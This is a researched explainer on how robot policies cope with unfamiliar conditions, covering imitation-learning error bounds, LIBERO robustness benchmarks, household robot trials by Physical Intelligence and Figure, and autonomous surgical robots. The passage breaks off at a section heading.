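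Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and the task has 100 steps. If mistakes don't affect later steps, an average run contains 0.1 wrong steps. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9, and the upper bound is 10. For a task of 200 steps, the average is 0.2 in the first case and 18.8 in the second, nearly four times as many as for 100 steps, and the upper bound is 40.

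Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave conditions for a much better bound. Now let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

Expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε

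With the same error rate and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the limit. But u is small only where the expert could recover within a few steps. An arm that misses a cup can reach for it again, whereas if it knocks the cup off the table, no later action can put it back, and u can be as large as T.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower the error rate in those situations. The policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy reached, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. The cycle repeats until the data include the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

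Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game whose track floats in space. A steering policy that learned only from the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps they added, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy that learned only from the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never showed what to do right next to one.

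The T² bound is a worst case, and later theory has shown that errors can grow either more slowly or faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation of a deterministic expert can also achieve linear growth if training uses a logarithmic loss and the policy has the same parameters at every step. They note that plain imitation remains the dominant method because consulting an expert during training is often expensive or infeasible. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as a robot's joint movements do, the errors of simple imitators can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign.

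Experiments have found current policies to be very sensitive to small errors of movement. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the commands of π0, the VLA that Xing and colleagues had tested for shortcuts. Without noise, π0 succeeded 96% of the time in simulation. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made π0 fail completely. Because the noise was added at every step, the experiment can't show whether π0 failed because errors compounded or because its movements were less precise, but Guo and colleagues consider compounding a likely cause.

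### LIBERO and its seven kinds of change

The simulation in that experiment was LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects on a tabletop. Its 40 standard tasks form four groups, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one task the arm puts a can of alphabet soup in a basket, and in another it pushes a plate to the front of a stove. The test scenes closely resemble those in the demonstrations, and by 2025 several policies succeeded in more than 95% of them.

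Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such policies after altering one thing at a time:

- **Camera:** the position, distance and angle of the camera that watches the scene from outside
- **Starting pose:** the angles of the arm's joints when the task begins
- **Wording:** the written instruction, as reworded by a language model
- **Lighting:** colour, direction, highlights and shadows
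- **Background:** the textures of the walls, floor and table
- **Image noise:** blur, fog and distortion
- **Layout:** extra objects on the table, or a new position for the target object

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten. OpenVLA is an early open VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that outputs continuous movements.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
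|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The ten policies' average success rate was 91% on the unchanged tasks, 28% with a different camera view and 31% with a different starting pose. These drops are far larger than the 11 to 14 points that ImageNet classifiers lost on new photographs. Fei and colleagues' description of the changes as modest fits some of them, such as turning the camera by 2°, but others placed the camera at twice the distance or moved it far around the scene.

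Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose changes the relation between the camera image and the movement the arm should make, while new lighting does not. If the outside camera shifts to the left, a cup appears further to the right in the image, and a policy that has linked image positions to movements will reach for the wrong place.

A second camera on the arm's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper, and the tests did not change its mounting. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 59.7% with the wrist view and 16.8% without it. Fei and colleagues also replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs using the wrist view alone. They almost always failed when both images were black.

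In the layout tests, adding unfamiliar objects to the table did little harm to several policies, but moving the target object did much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorized the target's position, which is predictable in LIBERO because the demonstrations keep the target in nearly the same place.

### Whether the policies follow the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' success rates by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues doubted that the smaller drop reflected a good understanding of language, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell substantially only on the Long tasks. They then named a different target in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm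 still tended to reach for the original object.

This resembles the camera shortcut that Xing and colleagues found. Robot datasets make such shortcuts likely because their instructions vary little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

A policy that ignored its instructions would lose nothing when they were reworded, but OpenVLA lost 50 points, so Fei and colleagues go too far when they write that almost all of the models ignore language. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, built a test from the Goal tasks that changes only the wording of the instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that seven VLAs lost between 22 and 52 points on it.

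The kind of paraphrase explains part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to new words for the objects. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on their paraphrases, but only 10.4 on a set in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that kept every reference to an object. This suggests that the policy matches familiar object words and depends less on the rest of the sentence. The explanation does not fit every policy, since the original OpenVLA lost 36.8 points even when the object references stayed.

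A single score for language robustness would mix two separate faults in a household robot. The robot may act on the scene instead of the request, bringing the soup when a person asks for the tomato sauce. Or its vocabulary may be too small, so that it does nothing when a person says "saucepan" and the demonstrations said "pot".

### Newer policies on the same tasks

Policies have improved considerably since those first results. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six newer ones on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. Four were VLAs and two were world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop on video. On unchanged LIBERO tasks, all six scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, too close to rank. On LIBERO-Plus, their average scores across the six kinds of change other than wording ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%.

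These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above, which come from Fei and colleagues' first analysis. For the released benchmark, they removed tasks that most policies had solved, leaving a harder set of 10,030. Wang and colleagues used this set, so the next table gives the older policies' scores on the same tasks. It also includes the three newer policies for which Wang and colleagues could follow the official procedure closely enough for a strict comparison.

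| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Average of six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 70.1 |
| FastWAM (world-action model) | 44.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 75.1 |
| π0.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 85.3 |

The best average success rate rose from about 70% to 85% in roughly a year. Fei and colleagues discarded tasks that the older policies found easy, which slightly favours the newer ones, but this lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average by only about 1.5 points, so most of the gain is real. The most striking improvement was from π0 to its successor π0.5, where success from a changed starting pose rose from 6% to 75%.

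Policies still struggle most when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. Across the six newer policies, success averaged 58% with a moved camera and 60% with a new starting pose, compared with 95% under new lighting. The most damaging change also differs by policy. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell to 38% when the arm started in a different pose, while FastWAM did well with a new pose but fell to 45% when the camera moved.

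A good score on the ordinary tasks did not predict a good score on the altered ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest ordinary average but came fifth of the six policies on LIBERO-Plus, although Wang and colleagues had not yet verified that run. The ordinary scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the policies, whereas in image classification ordinary accuracy was often a useful guide to accuracy under changed conditions.

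The policies differed more when instructions were paraphrased. Success on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% for FastWAM to 82% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, whose result is also provisional. On the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, success was 13 points higher on average and the policies ranked differently, even though both tests are meant to measure sensitivity to wording.

### Changes in the middle of a run

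LIBERO-Plus makes its changes before the arm starts to move, but in a home, someone may shift a cup while the arm is reaching for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers both kinds of change, with 22 made before a run and 20 during it. The changes during a run include moving the target, blocking the view, delaying the camera images and disturbing the arm's position.

All 17 policies tested succeeded less often when conditions changed. Changes during a run lowered success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average, and some policies lost enough more than others to change the ranking. FastWAM did better than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% against 93.3%) but worse when conditions changed during the run (70.1% against 73.8%). For LingBot-VA, a world-action model, whether a change did more harm before or during a run depended on what changed. It succeeded in 57% of runs when the place where it had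 to put the object moved beforehand, and in 29% when that place moved partway through. When the camera changed, it succeeded in 6% of runs if the change came beforehand and 61% if it came partway through.

Many policies issue a batch of commands before they use a new image, so carrying out only part of each batch brings in new information sooner. Across five kinds of change during a run, carrying out half of each batch raised average success from 21.6% to 24.1%, but carrying out only an eighth lowered it to 19.2%. New images are of little use to a policy that has not learned what to do in the new situation. Pausing the arm after the disturbance helped more, raising success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 16 points.

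Combined changes reduced success the most. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of runs when either of two changes occurred alone, but in only 9% to 13% when both occurred together. If the effects had been independent, π0.5 would have succeeded in about two-thirds of runs. The combined result calls for caution because the benchmark has only eight tasks. A policy that always solved one task and never the other seven would score 12.5%, so an oddity in how the simulator combines the two changes might also explain why such different policies had similar scores.

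These results are not comparable with those from LIBERO-Plus. On unchanged tasks, π0 scored 94.2% in LIBERO-Plus and 63.8% in LIBERO-Pro2.0. The difference must come from the choice of tasks, the version of the policy or the way the test program ran it. Policies can be compared within each benchmark, but the gap between a score on one and a score on the other would mostly reflect differences in procedure. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, guards against this by comparing each policy's score on altered tasks with its score on unchanged tasks from the same test program.

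### Training for robustness

The most direct remedy is to train on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with new cameras, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, wording and extra objects, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Under changes to the starting pose, which the new data did not include, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

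The gain did not carry over to the other benchmark. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, the retrained policy averaged 59.2% under changes made before a run, compared with 59.3% for the version trained without the extra data. Because of this risk, Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked developers not to train on the corruptions in their image benchmark.

Guo and colleagues proposed a more selective form of training, also called RobustVLA. It adds a small error to each demonstrated command, choosing the error that raises the policy's training loss the most, and trains the policy to cope with it. It also disturbs the image or rewords the instruction, and trains the policy to make the same movement as before. A selection rule tracks which disturbance currently does the most harm and uses it more often, while still trying the others.

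This training raised π0's average success from 62.6% to 76.6% under the paper's own 17 disturbances, which are not those of LIBERO-Plus. Success on undisturbed tasks barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training with randomly chosen disturbances gave 61.8%, no better than π0 without the added training, so variety alone did not produce the gain. Removing the selection rule lowered average success to 69.3%.

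The benefits varied by disturbance. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% when the image had dead pixels, but only from 37.1% to 40.8% when an external force pushed the arm, which training had not included. Movement errors also remained difficult, with success reaching just 36% under one common type of random command noise.

*RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) addresses a different cause of fragility, the further training that a pretrained policy usually needs for a new task. Training on a few dozen demonstrations from one setting can weaken the robustness the policy already had. RAFT first trains small add-on modules to describe which objects in the scene matter, where they are and how they should move, using example descriptions written by a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It then keeps these modules fixed while other parts of the policy learn the movements.

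RAFT succeeded in 75.0% of trials on a physical arm with new object colours, extra objects or a different tabletop, compared with 27.9% for ordinary further training. On a two-arm robot that had to open a box and put a toy inside, the rates were 70% and 35%. These estimates are probably rough, because RAFT's success rate on the single arm was higher in the altered settings than in the original one, where it was 63%.

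In simulated pick-and-place tasks, RAFT's advantage was much smaller. It succeeded in 83.2% of runs against 79.6% for ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance with 530 runs per method. The simulation was more useful for showing which part of the method matters. Two alternatives did worse than ordinary training, with success rates of 63.2% when the model trained on descriptions and movements together and 74.0% when the add-on modules could change in the second stage. Separating the stages therefore appears to be essential. Grover and colleagues did not vary the camera's position or the arm's starting pose in their single-arm trials, so RAFT's large gains there are little evidence of how it would handle the two hardest changes in LIBERO-Plus.

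LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 on ten runs of each of eight tasks, with altered cameras, arm positions, object positions and obstacles, and tested it on other tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path and from 78.7% to 91.7% with an altered arm position, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with an altered camera. Learning to go around an obstacle evidently transfers to new tasks more easily than learning to handle a new camera angle.

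### From the simulator to a physical arm

Simulation makes large tests practical. Wang and colleagues ran each policy through 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes three times, while Guo and colleagues' physical experiment had 40 trials for each of four types of disturbance. In a simulator, researchers can also isolate one cause by holding everything else fixed, and they can run tests that could break real equipment. Guo and colleagues left external forces out of their physical trials because the forces might have damaged the arm.

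A failure in simulation can be strong evidence of a weakness. If a policy fails when only the camera has moved, it depends on the camera's position, and installing it on a physical arm will not remove that dependence. Xing and colleagues caused the same sort of failure on a real arm by swapping camera positions.

Simulated success is weaker evidence, because physical objects slip, bend and stick in ways that a simulator only approximates, and physical sensors and motors have their own faults. Wang and colleagues state that their results do not validate real sensing and contact, safety or long-term reliability. The size of an improvement may also differ on a physical robot. RobustVLA gained 14 points over π0 in simulation, but with 25 demonstrations per task on a physical arm it beat the best alternative by 65.6 points. Every method in that experiment had succeeded in all trials without disturbances,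 so on the physical arm, too, the weaknesses appeared only when the researchers introduced disturbances.

The size of LIBERO-Plus can also mislead, because its 10,030 test cases are variations on 40 tasks in similar simulated scenes. They measure performance on those tasks precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how a policy would perform on a new task or in an ordinary kitchen. Measuring performance in ordinary kitchens requires tests in real homes.

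Success rates also don't measure safety. Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as safety certification because they leave out how hard the arm hits things, how close people are and what the hardware can withstand. π0.5 had the best average on LIBERO-Plus but still failed in about one altered run in seven. Its score would be the same whether the arm stopped short of the bowl in those runs or knocked it off the table.

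## Household robots in homes they have never seen

In a new home, the rooms, furniture and objects are all unfamiliar at once, whereas robot-arm benchmarks usually change one condition at a time. A mobile robot also has to find objects and travel to them before it can pick them up. As the robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *π0.5* (2025), even impressive demonstrations typically use robots designed for one environment, often with training data from the test scene itself. Physical Intelligence and a competitor, Figure, have both run zero-shot tests in real homes, meaning tests in places or on objects absent from the system's training data.

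### π0.5 and the number of training homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0.5, the VLA that later did best on LIBERO-Plus. In the home tests, it controlled wheeled robots with two arms, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras. When a person asks it to clean the bedroom, π0.5 first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then issues one second of movement commands to carry it out.

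Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, describe a broad mix of training data:

- about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes
- recordings of fixed arms in a wider range of homes, since these are lighter and easier to transport
- laboratory recordings of many types of robot
- web images with captions, questions and the locations of objects
- written labels for subtasks, and sessions in which a person talked the robot through a chore step by step

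The 400 hours resemble the test most closely, but they supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. To find out what the rest contributed, Black and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out one data source each time. They put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one into a drawer or a sink. The table gives the robot's success rates in percent.

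| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web images | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory recordings | 67 | 49 |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 57 | 31 |

Web images made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but added 20 points for new ones, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Recordings of fixed robot arms in other homes mattered most. Without them, the robot chose the right new object only 33% of the time, not far above the 20% expected of a policy that ignores the instruction. The two columns are not comparable because the new objects only had to go into a drawer, while some of the familiar ones had to go into a sink.

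Black and colleagues ran their most realistic test in three real homes that had supplied no training data. The robots attempted each of three tasks ten times in each home: putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes, and that its scores in mock kitchens and bedrooms were representative of those in real ones.

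The scoring gave partial credit. For the dishes, a robot earned one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and put three in the sink would score 7 out of 8, or 88%, with one item still out of place. Black and colleagues also removed some trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures or lack of time, whereas a household would count a breakdown as a failure. The scores therefore overstate reliability, though they are a fair measure of skill.

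Three homes are also a small sample. Even if a robot works in all three, the earlier calculation for records without failures still allows, with 95% confidence, that it would fail in up to 63% of other homes. Black and colleagues report persistent trouble with features such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes the arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

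In the more informative experiment, Black and colleagues trained models on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes. Each model trained on the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of the examples changed. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of training homes. The model trained on 104 homes did about as well as a control model that had also trained on data from the test homes.

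The robot therefore did these chores almost as well in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones. This does not show that it was reliable, because the control model made mistakes too, and training in more homes would not remove mistakes that a robot also makes in a home it knows. Varied wheeled-robot data was not enough by itself either, since models trained only on that data did significantly worse, even when it came from the test homes. Fang and colleagues had similarly traced the robustness of the image classifier CLIP to the variety of its training images.

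π0.5 sent target positions and speeds directly to simple motor controllers, with no separate collision detection or path planning. Any avoidance of furniture or people had to come from the learned policy itself.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran a larger test with a stricter scoring rule. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without new training. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Their model, Helix 2.5, controls the robot's whole body, including walking.

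Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore on data from other places, so only the homes and the objects were new (Park, 2026, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*). Staff set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed its findings. The robots used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home.

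Figure used one fixed model per chore in all 30 homes and chose it without using any test results. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any orientation and messed up the bedding. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and ran the evaluations blind. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

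Figure ran the same trials with a second policy that had the same design and was trained on the same chore data, but started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The table shows the results from Figure's chart, as Park reproduces them.

| Chore | What counts as success | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
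| Towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policy without pretraining, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The rule against partial credit greatly lowers scores on chores with many steps. Suppose a robot puts each toy away correctly 94% of the time, and its success with one toy doesn't affect its success with the others. It would score 94% under a partial-credit rule like the one for π0.5, but it would clear a room of 14 toys only 42% of the time, close to the 40% that Figure measured. To clear the room 95% of the time, it would have to put away 99.6% of toys correctly, failing with about one in 270 instead of one in 17. Figure's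 56% may therefore represent better performance than a much higher score under another rule, and it cannot be compared with π0.5's scores.

### What pretraining on human behaviour added

The pretraining data come from Index, a collection of videos of people doing ordinary tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people in 108 countries are paid to record themselves cooking, cleaning, folding laundry or stocking shelves. Every 1,000 hours of video cover 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Software discards poor recordings and near-duplicates, analysts look for attempts to cheat the filters, and the company rebalances the remaining videos so that common tasks do not dominate.

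华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three test chores made up more than 1.90% of Index. It is therefore unlikely that the model was simply drilled on those chores, although 1.90% of such a large collection can be a lot of video. When Figure announced Index, the app was taking in 30 minutes of video per second, or 43,200 hours a day before filtering. 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours, roughly twice the 400 hours of household recordings from wheeled robots used to train π0.5.

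Because pretraining was the only difference between the two policies, it very likely caused the rise from 8% to 56%. However, the comparison was with no pretraining at all, so it does not show that videos of people are better than other pretraining data, such as the web images and text from which most VLAs start. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model, but it also learned from data collected in the places where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as a Helix 02 policy for the same task and reached a similar success rate.

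Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. The models' errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the data grew. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, and the forecast missed by only 0.54% of the range that the experiment covered. This is good evidence that more video improves the prediction of movements. Success at chores may not rise as smoothly, since small movement errors can compound over a long task. Figure calls generalization a data problem, but other roboticists dispute that data alone will make robots dependable.

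### How precise the 56% is

A success rate from 420 trials is an estimate. If the trials are independent, the usual 95% interval extends on each side of the measured rate p by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 237/420 = 0.564 and n = 420, this comes to 0.047, so the interval runs from about 52% to 61%.

But the trials came from only 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If a home has dim lighting or a narrow gap beside the bed, several trials there may fail for the same reason, so another trial in that home adds less information than one in a new home. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per home. The correlation ρ is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if all trials in a home have the same outcome.

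If ρ is 0.2, with 14 trials in each home, the variance grows by a factor of 3.6. The 420 trials are then worth about 117 independent ones, and the interval runs from 47% to 65%. In the extreme case where ρ is 1, the robot always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the others, so the effective sample size is 30 and the interval runs from 39% to 74%. The totals are not enough to calculate ρ, because it depends on how the successes were spread across the homes.

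Pretraining shows a benefit even in the extreme case, because the widened interval for the policy without pretraining would extend only to about 18%, far below 39%.

These intervals also do not account for differences between the 30 homes and homes elsewhere. All 30 were rental homes in one part of California, and a rental may hold fewer belongings than a house where a family has lived for years. A flat in Mumbai or a farmhouse in Norway would be a further distribution shift, and more trials in the Bay Area would not reduce the uncertainty about how well the robot would work there.

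### What the home tests leave out

A robot with a 56% success rate that attempted three chores a day would leave an average of more than one unfinished each day. 华尔街见闻 notes that Figure itself does not consider general humanoid robotics solved. The consequences of a failure may matter more to an owner than how often the robot fails.

Helix 2.5 failed in 183 trials. As on LIBERO-Plus, the success rate counts all failures alike, whether the robot left one toy under the sofa or a person had to stop it before it hurt someone. This rule is sensible for measuring success, but a safety assessment needs to count the two kinds of failure separately and record how severe each could have been. The rule also depends on somebody being there to intervene, and at home that person might be asleep or in the next room.

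The chores were also fairly forgiving, because a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. If it dropped a pan of boiling water, it might scald somebody before it could react. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists what a product in daily use would have to cope with: children, pets, stairs, fragile items, hot appliances and unpredictable human behaviour. A toddler could grab the robot's leg while it carries something, or a cat could be lying under a duvet the robot is about to pull. A success rate on three chores doesn't measure how Helix 2.5 would handle such events, and safety standards for home robots treat these hazards separately from task performance.

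Even a perfect safety record over 420 trials would be weak evidence about injuries. By the 3/n rule, 420 trials without an injury put the upper limit on the injury rate at about 0.7% per chore. A robot that does three chores a day does about 1,100 a year, so this limit would allow nearly eight injuries a year in one home. Ruling out a rate that high would require many more hours of operation, including hours with worn grippers, dirty cameras and furniture that moves from week to week. Figure's trials lasted minutes, so they could not measure the effect of months of use.

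### Demonstration videos as evidence

Most people judge home robots by videos. A video can show that a robot did a chore at least once, under the conditions filmed. Estimating reliability also requires the number of attempts, which a video of a single success leaves out.

Figure's own results show how misleading the omission can be. Without pretraining, its policy made the bed in 16 of 140 trials, or 11%. If attempts are independent, a company that filmed 20 of them would have a 91% chance of getting at least one successful video.

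Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes with no resets or human intervention. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. These are real achievements in controlling a humanoid body, but the videos are not evidence about unfamiliar homes, because Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it worked. Figure later tested a newer model on bed-making in unfamiliar homes, and it succeeded 67% of the time.

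Viewers also cannot tell from the footage who is controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* recounts that people controlled part of this remotely and that Elon Musk did not mention it on stage. When IEEE Spectrum asked Figure what "fully autonomous" meant in an earlier video, an engineer, Jenna Reher, replied that staff had put the robot on the ground and started the task with no other input. This rules out a remote operator, but there could still have been any number of failed takes.

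Longer footage is better evidence. Figure released about four hours of video from the 30 homes, and 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes details that a success rate does not capture. After failing to grasp the last toy, the robot changed its angle and tried again. It folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes. If the other successful towel trials took as long, they alone would fill over seven hours at normal speed, so the released video is probably a selection. It is useful for studying how the robot moves and recovers, but the evidence for how often the robot succeeds is the count of 237 in 420.

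### Robots on sale and the people who steer them

The best-known home humanoid on the market is NEO, from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms, and has a soft body in a knitted suit to make contact with people safer. 1X opened orders in October 2025. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with a refundable deposit of $200.

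Orders for 1X's humanoid household robot Neo should not be counted as deliveries. The company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, heise online reported in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Robots from its new factory first went to internal testing, including in homes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote that the company needed to put more robots in its employees' homes and keep improving the product until it was ready for a general audience. In November 2026, SMARTmania was still describing what the first owners would receive, and it expected no deliveries outside the United States before 2027.

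Those owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks by itself, and cooking will be blocked at first. For anything the robot has not learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through the cameras in the robot's head and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to admit the operator by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Blurring people still leaves other private things visible, such as letters on a table, and the robot cannot clean the rooms it is barred from.

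Robots can also perform poorly under human control. In an early press trial, with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The trial is therefore evidence about the robot's body and its remote controls, not about how well the learned policy works.

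Remote operation is a practical answer to distribution shift because a person can understand a kitchen that is new to the policy. Sessions in customers' homes also supply training data from the conditions in which the robot will work, so 1X wants owners to share them, though it says sharing is optional. But a booked session helps only with chores the owner expects to be difficult, and does not protect against a sudden mistake in a chore the robot does alone. If a company reports the share of chores its robots completed, the figure describes the policy only if it excludes chores in which a person controlled the robot.

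Cheaper machines have already reached buyers in China. PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and built its 10,000th robot in early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Production on this scale shows that a company can make the hardware consistently, but it does not measure how many chores the robots finish or how often they hurt someone. The founder of Unitree Robotics, a competitor, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households will.

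## Surgical and delivery robots in hospitals

Robots assist in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but a surgeon controls every movement. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots as having no autonomy. A learned policy that operates in the surgeon's place has to make the adjustments for unusual anatomy that the surgeon makes now, and some of its mistakes cannot be undone.

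### How SRT-H works

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) is a learned policy for a research version of da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SRT-H* on one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon puts three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and three on the artery that supplies it, then cuts each tube between its clips. The most feared complication of the operation is injury to the bile duct, which *SurgStreamer* (2026) links to surgeons mistaking one structure for another before they clip and cut.

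The stage consists of 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a starting position. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how SRT-H divides the work between two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first network takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical area. It outputs the next task in words (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as moving the right gripper away from the operator) and a yes-or-no flag that determines which of the two instructions the second network receives. The second network combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

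The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders, each removed from the animal with the liver still attached. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations, some 20 hours in all. In the recovery demonstrations, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to correct it. Like DAgger, this is meant to teach the policy to recover from its mistakes, but here people had to guess those mistakes in advance. The team also used a version of DAgger to refine the first network.

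The data are less varied than the number of demonstrations suggests. The operators recorded about 540 demonstrations per organ, using clips that did not lock and stopping the scissors before they closed so that they could repeat each task on the same tissue. The policy was therefore trained on thousands of movements but only 34 anatomies. Both operators were research assistants trained by a surgical resident, and one of them recorded 31 of the 34 organs.

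### What eight successes support

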